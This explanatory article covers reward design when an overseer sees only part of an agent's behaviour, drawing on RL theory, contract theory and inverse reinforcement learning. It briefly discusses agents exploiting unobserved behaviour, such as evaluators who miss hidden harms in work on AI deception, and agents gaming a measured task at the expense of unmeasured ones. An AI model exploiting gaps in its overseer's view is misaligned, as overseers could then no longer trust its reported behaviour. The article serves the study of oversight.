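# Reward design when the overseer sees only part of an agent's behaviour

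## Trajectories, rewards and what an overseer can see

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries out behaviour and receives a number, the reward, for each attempt. The training procedure then shifts the agent toward behaviour that received higher rewards. Robots learn to walk this way, and companies use a version of it to turn raw language models into assistants. The overseer is the person or system that sets the reward and wants certain behaviour. Reward design is the problem of choosing a reward that is highest for the behaviour the overseer wants.

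An overseer can reward only what it observes. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a teacher who bases grades only on the final exam, so students may neglect the homework and cram the night before. The same problem arises with chatbots. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who rate ChatGPT's answers do not see the online material the model read to produce them, although the ratings may be used in training. How much an overseer can achieve with such a limited view is partly a mathematical question, and most of the mathematics is short.

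### A delivery robot

A robot carrying a parcel starts at a depot. It can go round by the path, cut across the flowerbed, or stay where it is. From the path or the flowerbed, it carries on to the door. The depot, path, flowerbed and door are *states*, the situations the robot can be in, and its moves, including staying put, are *actions*. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, and it may involve chance ("path with probability 0.9, otherwise flowerbed"). A *trajectory* is one complete run, with every state and action in order, such as depot, go round, path, carry on, door.

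Suppose the overseer values a delivery at 10 and a trampled flowerbed at −8. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its *return*, written G. Delivery by the path has a return of 10, delivery across the flowerbed has a return of 2, and staying put has a return of 0. (Many models discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that comes t steps in by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. Here γ is 1.) A policy's expected return is the average return over the trajectories it may produce, weighted by their probabilities, so the 0.9 policy above earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

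An *observation function* maps each trajectory to what the overseer sees of it. If the only camera is above the door, the path run and the flowerbed run map to the same recording: two empty frames, then the robot at the door. If the camera sometimes drops frames, the function is random and gives each trajectory a probability for each possible recording.

### Whose view is partial

In most of the reinforcement learning literature, it is the agent, not the overseer, that has partial information. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) describes a POMDP as a process in which the agent receives an observation produced by each state, rather than the state itself, and its policy chooses actions from the history so far. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable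 Markov Decision Processes* (2026) recalls the classic result that an agent can turn the problem into a fully observed one by keeping a running estimate of the hidden state from past observations. Researchers have long considered policies based only on the latest observation inadequate.

An observer can try to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Even seeing all of the behaviour leaves the reward partly undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that an optimal policy determines the reward only up to changes that leave the same actions optimal. If a robot always takes the path instead of crossing the flowerbed, an observer can infer that the path has the higher reward, but not whether the difference is 8 or 0.8. An observer who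 sees only part of the behaviour has this problem and is also missing some of the evidence.

The third position is the evaluator, the person who judges trajectories to supply feedback for training. Lang and colleagues study the case where the policy has access to the full state but the human's feedback depends only on a sequence of observations. For example, the robot's sensors register tulips under its wheels, but the camera over the door does not. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, likewise give the designer a stream of observations separate from the agent's, and note that the designer may also see more than the agent does. Below, "partial observation" means the overseer's or the evaluator's view unless the text names the agent's.

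### What comparisons reveal under a full view

People who can recognise good behaviour often cannot write down numbers like 10 and −8 for it. A common remedy is to show an evaluator two trajectories, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to many such answers. The usual assumption is that the evaluator prefers a trajectory with return G to one with return G′ with probability

$$p = \sigma(\beta(G - G')), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

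The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so the evaluator is equally likely to choose either of two equally good trajectories, and mistakes become rarer as the difference grows. The positive number β measures how reliable the evaluator is. If β = 0.25, an evaluator who follows the robot and sees everything prefers the path run to the flowerbed run with probability σ(2), about 0.88, and the flowerbed run to no delivery with probability σ(0.5), about 0.62.

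Because σ never takes the same value twice, one can run the formula backwards:

$$G - G' = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A preference rate of 0.88 implies a return difference of 8, and a rate of 0.62 implies a difference of 2. If staying put has unknown return c, the flowerbed run must return c + 2 and the path run c + 10. Comparisons cannot reveal c, because it cancels in every difference. But c is not needed to rank policies, since adding it to every trajectory's return adds c to every policy's expected return. So if the overseer sees everything and gives enough answers to determine each p exactly, the comparisons determine the return function up to an additive constant, and therefore the optimal policy. Lang and colleagues state the result in this form and credit it to Skalse and colleagues.

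The reward at each step is less certain than the return. If the robot gets an extra 3 for entering the path and loses 3 on leaving it, the total for every complete run stays the same. This kind of reshuffling is called potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons of complete runs leave it undetermined, along with the rewards for moves the agent can never reach, but determine everything else about the reward.

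The overseer would learn less from an evaluator who never made mistakes. If she always picks the better trajectory, her answers show only the order of the returns, so returns of 10, 2 and 0 produce the same answers as returns of 10, 9 and 0. A noisy evaluator's error rates also depend on how far apart the returns are. That information matters if the robot also has a risky move that ends in a clean delivery half the time and in no delivery otherwise, for an expected return of 5. The risky move is better than the flowerbed if the flowerbed returns 2, but worse if it returns 9.

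The derivation relies heavily on an assumption about the exact form of human error, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not reveal sizes. Lang and colleagues say the assumption is false in practice. They keep it because it is optimistic, and they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. The derivation also needs an evaluator who responds to the whole trajectory. An evaluator who watches through the door camera can compare only what she believes happened, and those beliefs cause other failures, which the installation log case covers.

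### Equal observations, equal pay

Leave the evaluator aside and let the overseer write the reward directly, as any function ρ whatever of the recording. Let O(τ) be the recording that trajectory τ produces, and P^π(τ) the probability that policy π produces τ. The policy's expected reward is

$$\sum_{\tau} P^{\pi}(\tau)\,\rho(O(\tau)) = \sum_{o} P^{\pi}(o)\,\rho(o),$$

where P^π(o) adds up the probabilities of all trajectories that end in the recording o. On the right-hand side the trajectories have gone. Only the distribution of recordings is left, so an overseer must pay two policies the same whenever they produce the same distribution, whatever ρ is.

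The path policy and the flowerbed policy both produce the observation "robot at the door" with certainty, so both earn the same reward for arrival, whether the overseer sets it at 10 or 10,000. Behaviour is *enforceable* if some reward computed from the observations makes it strictly better for the agent than every alternative. Here the overseer can enforce delivery of the parcel, but not delivery by the path.

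Wu and colleagues describe a version of this problem on a four-by-four grid. The overseer can place extra reward on only one cell, and two different routes to the same goal pass through it. Both routes earn the same total whatever extra reward the overseer places there, so neither can be the agent's only best choice. The overseer in this model sees all of the agent's behaviour, but limiting where it can place reward has the same effect as limiting what it can see.

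Another of their grids shows why the definition requires "strictly better". The agent already has one goal worth 3 to it and another worth 2. The overseer can add at most 1 on the way to the goal worth 2, so the best she can do is make the two goals tie at 3. Her payoff is then 1 if the agent breaks the tie in her favour and 0 otherwise.

Equal pay has a less obvious consequence. Give the door camera a clock and the robot a third route, a long lane round the back. The flowerbed always gets it there on time and the lane always makes it late. On the path there is a gate, shut half the time, so the path is on time with probability 0.5. The overseer still wants the path. Each route now produces a different distribution of recordings, which looks like progress. Here is what each earns, on average, under three ways of paying:

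| Pay for on time / late | Flowerbed | Path | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 4 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 / 10 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 / 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The path's reward is always the average of the rewards for the flowerbed and the lane, so it can tie with them but never exceed both. A robot that tosses a coin at the depot to choose between the two produces exactly the path's distribution.

The general result treats each distribution of recordings geometrically, as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies over a fixed number of steps, so these policies produce finitely many points. If the agent picks one of these policies at random before it starts (a mixed policy, in the POMDP literature), it can also achieve any weighted average of the points. A policy that remembers its past can achieve the same averages by randomising as it goes.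 The achievable distributions therefore fill a solid shape with flat sides, whose corners are the points that are not averages of other points in the shape. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so a reward can make a distribution the unique best only if that distribution is a corner, and every corner is the unique best under some reward.

In *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, Yang (2026) proves both directions for a planning problem with the same geometry. In the paper's example, a dispatcher's options lead to totals on two criteria, and the achievable totals include (0,0), (2,0), (0,2), (2,2) and (1,2). The first four are the corners of a square, and (1,2) is the midpoint of the top edge. No weights give (1,2) a higher score than all the others. With weights of 1 and 1, it scores 3 and (2,2) scores 4. With weights of −1 and 1, it scores 1 and (0,2)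 scores 2. When the first criterion has zero weight, it ties with both (0,2) and (2,2).

A behaviour can be a corner even if the overseer cannot see the misdeed itself. Suppose crossing the flowerbed leaves mud on the wheels that shows up on the door camera in 30% of runs. No mix of flowerbed and lane now looks the same to the overseer as the path, because any mix that includes the flowerbed sometimes shows mud. Suppose also that the reward is 10 for arriving clean and on time, 0 for arriving late or not at all, and −10 for mud. The expected reward is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 for the flowerbed, 5 for the path and 0 for the lane, so the mud is enough to enforce the path even though most flowerbed runs don't show it. The rarer the mud, the larger the penalty has to be. If mud showed up in only 1% of flowerbed runs, the penalty would have to exceed 490.

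All of this assumes that the agent's actions take no effort. When they do take effort, the corresponding condition is that payment can induce an action unless some mix of other actions yields the same outcomes with less effort (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*).

### Rewards without a memory

So far the overseer could look at a whole recording before choosing a reward. In standard reinforcement learning, each reward depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. Researchers call such a reward Markov. This restriction is a disadvantage even when the overseer sees everything.

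*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the instruction "always move the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The four policies that always move left, right, up or down are equally acceptable, and all other policies are wrong. No Markov reward ranks those four strictly above the rest.

A corridor with two junctions shows why. At each junction the robot turns left or right, and it can continue whichever way it turns. The overseer sets rewards of L₁ for left and R₁ for right at the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ at the second. The two consistent runs, in which the robot turns the same way both times, earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂. The two inconsistent runs earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Each pair of runs has the same combined total, L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, so no choice of rewards can make both consistent runs earn more than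 both inconsistent ones.

The equal-pay argument applies here too. The expected value of a Markov reward depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, and these frequencies are called the occupancy measure. A robot that goes left-left half the time and right-right half the time turns left at each junction in 50% of its runs. So does a robot that alternates between left-right and right-left. An overseer who bases rewards on these frequencies must reward both robots equally, although one obeys the instruction on every run and the other never does. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the achievable frequencies again form a solid with flat sides, and Wu and colleagues prove that its corners are exactly the deterministic policies. In the corridor it is a square, with left-left and right-right at opposite corners. Expected reward is a weighted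 sum of the frequencies, so it can be highest at both of these corners only if it is the same everywhere on the square.

A reward that depends on the recorded past can enforce matching turns. It gives 1 at the second junction if the turn matches the first, so consistent runs return 1 and the others 0. Equivalently, adding the last turn to the state ("second junction, having gone left") makes the reward Markov again. Reward machines do this systematically. A reward machine, as *RM-VLM* (2026) defines it, has a finite number of internal states that change as events occur, so the environment state and machine state together hold whatever part of the past the reward needs. Because this memory is finite, ordinary reward machines cannot handle some tasks, and *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) names counting as one. The recorded past also includes only what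 the camera caught, so if the first junction is out of view, the reward still cannot enforce matching turns.

Abel and colleagues studied three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, and as a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward expresses. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm, based on linear programming, that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. To see how common the failures are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of some small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the share of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

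In one of their counterexamples, two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, and the task asks for one and forbids the other. Bowling and colleagues object that the two produce identical distributions of histories, so a preference between them is not about outcomes. That seems right, and it applies the equal-pay principle to what an overseer can sensibly want. They do not raise this objection to tasks like the direction task. They show that if preferences over histories meet the usual axioms of rational choice, a reward computed from the full history always exists. At each step, this reward equals the change in how good the history so far is. A Markov reward needs a further axiom, roughly that adding the same first step to two histories scales the preference between them by a fixed factor and never reverses it. Tasks in which the right second turn depends on the first violate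 that axiom.

How much does an overseer lose by sticking to Markov rewards? If all she wants is one particular policy, very little. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that under a full view some Markov reward makes any given policy optimal, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Their negative results are about getting the whole ranking of policies right:

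- With several objectives, a single Markov reward reproduces the ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. "Do as well as possible on whichever objective is going worst" is out, apart from degenerate cases.
- An overseer may prefer a reliable 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by bending the scale of value. For discount factors of at least 0.5, Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can bend the return this way across all conceivable trajectories. It can only stretch and shift it. They allow an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where each state has a single history behind it, which is memory by another route.
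- For an instruction such as "always be able to return to the start", a suitable reward exists in each known environment, but no single reward works in all of them. More memory would not help here, since a complete film of what the robot did need not show what it could have done.

Skalse and Abate care about whole rankings because training rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to order the mediocre ones correctly. Similarly, an "enforceable" behaviour is best under the reward, but training may not find it. Abel and colleagues explicitly leave the learning process out of their analysis. In the mud example, the path is the unique best policy, averaging 5 against the flowerbed's 4. But a robot's first three trips across the flowerbed all come out clean about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), each earning the full 10, and a robot that explores little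 may then keep crossing it. Wu and colleagues bound the overseer's loss from an agent that is only nearly optimal, and the bound tightens as the gap between the best policy and the runner-up grows. Doubling the fine for mud to 20 widens this gap, leaving the path at 5 and dropping the flowerbed to 1.

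## Paying for outcomes when the agent's actions are hidden

In the delivery examples, every route was equally easy for the robot. Careful work is usually harder than careless work for people, and also for a policy whose reward already penalizes it for using time or fuel. Economists have studied this problem for decades under the name moral hazard. The agent chooses an action that the overseer, whom economists call the principal, cannot see. The agent bears the burden of that action, while the principal can pay only for its outcome.

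### The price of care

A shop sends parcels by courier. Careful packing costs the courier 3 in effort and raises the chance that a parcel arrives intact from 0.6 to 0.9. The shop sees only the parcel's condition on arrival, and pays a bonus b if it is intact. A careful courier expects 0.9b − 3 and a careless one expects 0.6b, so care is worth his while if 0.3b is at least 3. The bonus must be at least 3/0.3 = 10. (At exactly 10 he is indifferent. Contract theorists usually assume he then does what the overseer wants, and any amount above 10 makes care strictly better.)

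In general the smallest bonus is the cost of care divided by the difference it makes to the chance of success:

| Success with care | Smallest bonus | Average payment | An intact parcel must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 210 |
| 0.61 | 300 | 183 | 18,300 |
| 0.6 | none works | – | – |

The last column gives the lowest value of an intact parcel at which the shop gains by inducing care. If the shop could watch the packing, it would pay 3 for care, and in the first row it would want care whenever an intact parcel was worth at least 10. Because it can't watch, it pays 9 on average in that row, which covers the 3 for care and the 6 that a careless courier could already collect. In the bottom row, both ways of packing lead to the same results, so the shop has to pay the same for both.

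Fines would help. If the shop paid 4 for an intact parcel and charged 6 for a broken one, a careful courier would average 3, which equals his cost, and a careless one would average 0. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring the action brings no gain if the agent is risk neutral, meaning he cares only about his average pay. Computer scientists' models typically rule out fines, an assumption called limited liability, so the courier keeps his extra 6.

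With more actions and outcomes, the overseer can use linear programming to find the cheapest contract that gets the agent to take each action, then choose the action that leaves her the most. Dütting and colleagues work through a case with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7 to the overseer. Idling costs the agent nothing and always yields 0. Moderate effort costs 1 and yields 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The best contract pays 3 for the outcome worth 7. It pays nothing for the outcome worth 1, even though the overseer values it, because that outcome is more likely after moderate effort than after high effort. She keeps 3.5 on average. If she instead gave the agent a fixed share of the value, she could keep at most 3 on average.

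One drawback of optimal contracts is that they can pay less for a better result. They can also fail if the assumed probabilities are slightly wrong. Dütting and colleagues also describe a result by the economist Gabriel Carroll: if the agent may have actions the overseer doesn't know about, paying the agent a fixed share of the outcome's value gives the overseer the best worst-case guarantee.

### Which extra signals are worth using

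Suppose a colleague sees bubble wrap on the packing bench in 80% of careful jobs and 40% of careless ones, regardless of what happens later on the road. The shop now pays only if the colleague saw bubble wrap and the parcel arrived intact. A careful courier earns the bonus with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and a careless one with probability 0.24. The bonus falls to 3/0.48 = 6.25, and the average payment halves from 9 to 4.5.

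If an event has probability p with care and q without it, the average payment is

$$p \cdot \frac{3}{p-q} = \frac{3}{1-q/p},$$

so all that matters is how much rarer the event is without care. Even a weak clue lowers q/p. If the colleague noticed bubble wrap in 50% of careful jobs and 45% of careless ones, the average payment would still fall to 7.5. A customer rating that depends only on the parcel's condition leaves q/p unchanged, and the shop gains nothing by using it.

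Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved the general result for an agent who dislikes risk. Let x be the outcome, y an extra signal, a the agent's effort, and f(x, y; a) the probability (or density) of seeing x and y together. The signal is worthless if f splits into two factors,

$$f(x,y;a) = g(x,y)\,h(x;a),$$

because effort then appears only alongside x, and y contains no further evidence about it. If f does not split this way, some contract that uses y makes both sides strictly better off.

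Tying a small enough amount of the agent's pay to a signal always helps, even if the signal is very noisy. The noise makes the agent's pay riskier, but for small amounts the harm from that risk grows with the square of the amount, while the incentive grows in proportion to it. Holmstrom concludes that both sides can gain from even casual supervision, if it costs nothing.

His rule for setting pay follows the evidence in the same way. If the overseer is risk neutral, the agent's pay s(x) satisfies

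$$\frac{1}{U'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{f_a(x;a)}{f(x;a)},$$

where U′ is the value to the agent of a little more money, λ and μ are constants, and f_a/f measures how much likelier extra effort would make the outcome x. Without the last term pay would be flat, which is the best insurance. In one of his examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average. An owner who could see the effort would get 1 unit of it for a flat 1/4. If she sees only the running time x, she pays (1/4 + x/2)² and gets half the effort. Now suppose the machine can also stop because of a part he does not maintain. If the owner can find out which part failed, she should pay him more, for the same running time, when it was not his, and any given level of effort becomes cheaper to induce.

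The theorem does not quantify a signal's value, and a costly signal may not be worth collecting. Holmstrom also notes that an informative signal may be useless if the overseer can use only certain kinds of contract, such as one that pays a fixed percentage of the outcome. His proof covers only small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition that covers both small and large changes.

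### Two tasks, one of them measured

The courier had only one task. In his 2016 Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom describes how his work moved from such narrow models to ones in which employees have several tasks. The central paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

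Suppose an extra hour of drill is worth 10 to the school and an extra hour of discussion is worth 30. Test scores measure drill exactly and discussion not at all. The teacher does some of each without extra pay, but every extra hour of drill makes her drop half an hour of discussion. The school then gains 10 from the drill and loses 15 from the lost discussion. When the measurement is exact, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per hour of drill reduces to

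$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of another hour of drill and of discussion, and the fraction, built from the curvature of the teacher's effort cost, is the amount of discussion that an hour of drill displaces. Here the bonus is 10 − 30 × 0.5 = −5. The school would like to penalise good scores, but a teacher can lower scores at no effort, so in practice the best bonus is zero. If drill displaced only 0.2 hours of discussion, the bonus would be 4. If it made discussion easier and added half an hour, the bonus would be 25.

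The problem is worst when the tasks compete for the same hours. Suppose a builder is happy to work eight hours for a flat fee, and the value of the job is the hours he spends on workmanship multiplied by the hours he spends on finishing quickly. For a flat fee he is willing to split his day evenly, and the job is worth 4 × 4 = 16. With even the smallest bonus for speed, he spends all his hours on speed and the job is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat fee is best in this kind of case even if the builder does not mind risk. They suggest that this is why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial ones, where the buyer can specify and check quality, often do.

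They also cite evidence from real firms. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees, who also own the long-run value of the business, kept at least 90% of sales. Among electronics firms, how hard it was to measure individual salespeople's results best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales force instead of independent agents. One remedy they derive is to give one person the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another person the rest.

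### Many steps

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put a problem like the courier's into every state of a longer process, which they call a hidden-action principal-agent Markov decision process. At each step:

1. The overseer sees the state s and offers a contract b, which lists a non-negative payment b(o) for each possible outcome o.
2. The agent sees the state and the contract and chooses an action a.
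3. The action produces an outcome at random, with probabilities that depend on s and a.
4. The agent receives r(s,a) + b(o), where r(s,a) is typically a cost, and the overseer receives her own reward for the outcome minus b(o).
5. The outcome, together with s, determines the probabilities of the next state.

The overseer sees states and outcomes but not the agent's actions. The agent plans ahead and may accept less now to reach a state where contracts pay more.

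Ivanov and colleagues look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of policies in which each side does the best it can from every state onward. Their algorithm can start from any contracts, even ones that pay nothing. It computes the agent's best policy under those contracts, then the overseer's best contracts for that agent, and repeats. The last step becomes correct first, then the one before it, and so on, so a process of T steps needs at most T + 1 rounds.

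For larger problems, both sides learn from experience by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each choice. The overseer uses linear programming to find the smallest payments. On random decision trees, the learned contracts came within 1–2% of the best possible result against an agent that responded perfectly, although they recommended the optimal action in only about 90% of states. The mistakes were probably in states that are rarely reached or matter little.

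The second experiment used the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a seven-by-seven grid. A coin is worth 1 to an agent of the same colour and 0.2 to the other agent. Selfish agents take both colours, which lowers their combined reward. The learned contracts raised the combined reward to the level that fully cooperative agents reached, and the payments used just over 30% of it. New agents trained from scratch under these contracts took the recommended action in about 80–90% of states. A simpler scheme that paid out the same share without targeting the payments did much worse. Because payments in this experiment depended directly on the agents' actions, it tests whether an overseer can learn to target payments, but not whether she can cope with hidden actions.

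### Pay that depends on history

In those contracts, pay depends on the current state and outcome. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) shows that an overseer can do better if she also takes into account how the agent reached that state. In the paper's example, the agent first chooses between a good route, which costs it 1/4 and earns the overseer 1, and a free route that earns her nothing. Both routes lead to the same workshop, where diligent work costs the agent 1/2 and always produces a result worth 2. Sloppy work costs 1/8 and produces that result half the time. To get diligent work, the overseer must pay 3/4 for the result, which leaves the agent with a surplus of 1/4.

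If pay depends only on the state, the overseer must also pay 1/4 for the good route. She keeps 1 − 1/4 on the first choice and 2 − 3/4 on the second, or 2 in total. If pay can depend on history, she pays nothing for the route and offers the 3/4 in the workshop only to an agent that took the good route. The surplus of 1/4 then also covers the cost of the route, and she keeps 9/4 in total.

State-only pay is also hard to compute. Bollini and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal state-only scheme is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. Their proof encodes the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. The problem becomes easier when pay can depend on history, even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially. The overseer can replace the history with a single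 number, called a promise, that measures how much the agent can still expect to gain by following her recommendations. In the example, the promise in the workshop is 1/4 after the good route and 0 after the free one. Bollini and colleagues round promises to a grid and work backwards from the last step. The resulting contracts may leave the agent a small gain from disobeying, so the researchers add a small share of the overseer's own reward to each payment. This removes the incentive to disobey but slightly reduces what the overseer gains. The computation takes polynomial time.

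The overseer has to be willing to carry out her threats. Ivanov and colleagues rule out threats, so pay that depends only on the state is enough for the equilibrium they look for. In one of their examples, threatening to pay nothing in one state raises the overseer's average gain from 1 to 1.04. But an agent that does everything right still lands in that state 10% of the time, and no useful work gets done there. A learning agent lands in such states more often because it explores.

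History matters more when it contains evidence about what the agent did. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who values a working program at 5. Effort before the mid-term presentation costs the student 1.8 and gives a 90% chance of passing it. Without that effort, the student always fails it. A student who passes always goes on to succeed, and one who fails still has a 10% chance without further work. If the teacher pays only for final success, she has to offer about 2.22 to motivate the early effort, and she keeps about 2.53 on average. Zhang and Fang's contract pays 2 for passing the presentation and 0.1 for final success, and she keeps about 2.66 on average. Passing is better evidence of early effort than final success is, because a student never passes without that effort.

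Midpoint payments provably bring no gain when the midpoint shows only how lucky the project has been, or when the final result already shows what state the project was in at the midpoint. This agrees with Holmstrom's theorem. The right to cancel a project at the midpoint can still be valuable when the midpoint shows only luck, because it lets the overseer drop projects that are likely to fail.

### Learning what to pay

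So far the overseer has known the probabilities. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies an overseer who has to learn them while paying the agent. Her regret is the total she loses over T rounds compared with using the best contract from the start. If she knows the agent's costs, her regret grows at most like √T, both for single decisions and for processes with many steps. If she doesn't, the paper's bound for single decisions is T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the two bounds after a million rounds are 1,000 and 10,000. Cutting the bound on average loss per round to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds in the first case and 1,000 times as many in the second.

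The rate is slower because the overseer has to learn about bad actions. The smallest bonus that induces care depends on the outcomes of careless work, so she has to induce some careless work to measure them. If she knows the costs, she can avoid most of this by adjusting the contract and watching where the agent switches from one action to another. The bounds also assume that each action makes some event more likely than any other action does, by at least λ. A payment of the cost difference divided by λ is then enough to induce the action, as with the courier's 3/0.3, and the bounds get worse as λ shrinks. The overseer in this model sees each action afterwards, although she cannot base pay on it, so an overseer who never sees the actions would have less to learn from.

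Experiments on learning contracts against trained agents have mostly used simple contracts. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) gives an algorithm in which the overseer and several agents learn at the same time, and each contract gives an agent a fixed share of the reward. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), an overseer delegated mathematics problems to an agent that could use either of two small Llama language models. Over 3,000 episodes, the overseer tried 21 possible shares and settled on one close to the theoretical best.

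### When the agent is a trained policy

A company that hires another firm's AI agent pays money for it and is in the same position as the shop. An overseer who trains her own policy has more freedom because her rewards are numbers in a program. She spends no more money on a bonus of 300 than on a bonus of 10, she can use negative rewards, and the policy cannot quit. Standard training also aims to maximize average return, so she does not have to compensate the agent for risk.

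This makes much of the economics irrelevant to her. In Bollini and colleagues' example, the agent behaves identically under both schemes, and the improvement from 2 to 9/4 comes entirely from paying the agent less. But the bottom row of the courier's table is as bad for her as for the shop, so she is limited by missing information before expense becomes a constraint.

Weak evidence is still a problem because it slows learning. Suppose she sets each bonus at twice the minimum, so that care earns 3 more on average. If success rates are 0.9 with care and 0.6 without, it takes about 60 trials of each way of packing for this lead to reach twice its standard error. If the rates are 0.61 and 0.6, the bonus is 600, single rewards range from −3 to 600, and it takes about 76,000 trials of each. Larger bonuses reduce this only to about 19,000, because they increase the variation due to luck along with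 the benefit of care. Wu, Chen and colleagues cap payments partly to limit such variance, and accept that the cap may exclude the best contract.

Extra signals can also reduce the number of trials the courier's trainer needs, but the contract that does this may differ from the one that saves money. With very large bonuses, she needs about 15 trials of each kind if she rewards intact parcels alone, and about 7 if she also requires the colleague's sighting of bubble wrap. When the sighting is weak evidence (50% against 45%), requiring both raises the number to about 55, even though the same rule saved the shop money. She would do better to reward intact parcels and add a small separate bonus for the sighting.

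A trained policy also rarely maximises its reward exactly. A courier who responds perfectly ignores a bonus of 9.9 and obeys one of 10.1, so a bonus set slightly too low can fail completely. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) studies agents that may choose any nearly best action. Ivanov and colleagues add small extra payments so that such agents still choose the intended action, and they needed these payments on a smaller Coin Game grid. An overseer whose rewards are free can widen the margin, as with the doubled fine for mud.

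The agent may also be wrong about what its actions do. If the courier believes that care raises the chance of success only to 0.7, he will ignore any bonus below 30. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) reports small simulations in which the overseer knew the true probabilities and the agent had different ones. She had to promise more than she would to an agent with correct beliefs, but paid out less, because the agent overestimated how often it would collect. The paper also gives a method for inferring the agent's beliefs from its choices, given a list of candidate beliefs. A policy that has explored too little is also wrong about what its actions do, like the robot whose first trips across the flowerbed all came out clean.

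The multitask problem remains even when reward costs nothing to give, and a larger reward for the measured task can draw even more effort away from the unmeasured one. A flat fee works for the builder only if he does decent work anyway. A policy learns nothing from a flat reward and keeps whatever habits it already had. Giving the unmeasured task to a second policy has the same problem, since that policy would also need a reward to learn from.

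## Inferring a patrolling robot's aims from a partial view

An overseer who cannot write down a suitable reward can try to infer one by watching an agent that already does the job well, then train her own agent on it. This is a practical use of inverse reinforcement learning, but the overseer's view is often blocked. On a factory floor, for example, other workers walk in front of the camera. Much of the research on this problem uses a test in which one robot has to sneak past two others.

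### The patrol

In *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions* (2014), Bogert and Doshi had two wheeled robots patrol the hallways of a building. A third robot, the learner, started in a side room and watched through the open door. It had to reach a goal without coming within about three grid cells of a patroller that was facing it. The learner knew the map and how often the patrollers' moves failed, but not their route.

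The learner first watched for a fixed time and inferred a reward for each patroller. It then computed the best policy under each reward and used these policies to predict both robots' movements from where it had last seen them. It searched for a path and a departure time that would keep it out of their sight. If it found none, it went back to watching.

Inferring the patrollers' reward is useful even when the learner only needs to know where they will be. Sightings cover only the cells in view, but the learner can combine the reward with the map to predict what a patroller does in unobserved cells.

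### Matching feature counts

The usual method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_k \theta_k\,\phi_k(s,a).$$

Each feature φ_k is either 1 or 0. In the patrol, one feature is 1 whenever the robot moves to a new cell, and others are 1 when it turns around at a particular place. The patrollers' actual weights rewarded moving and turning around at the ends of the hallway, and penalised turning around in the middle. The learner knows the features and has to find the weights θ_k. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, does this as follows:

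1. Count how often each feature occurs in each observed trajectory, and average over the trajectories. These averages are the *feature expectations*.
2. Start from arbitrary weights and compute the feature expectations they would produce.
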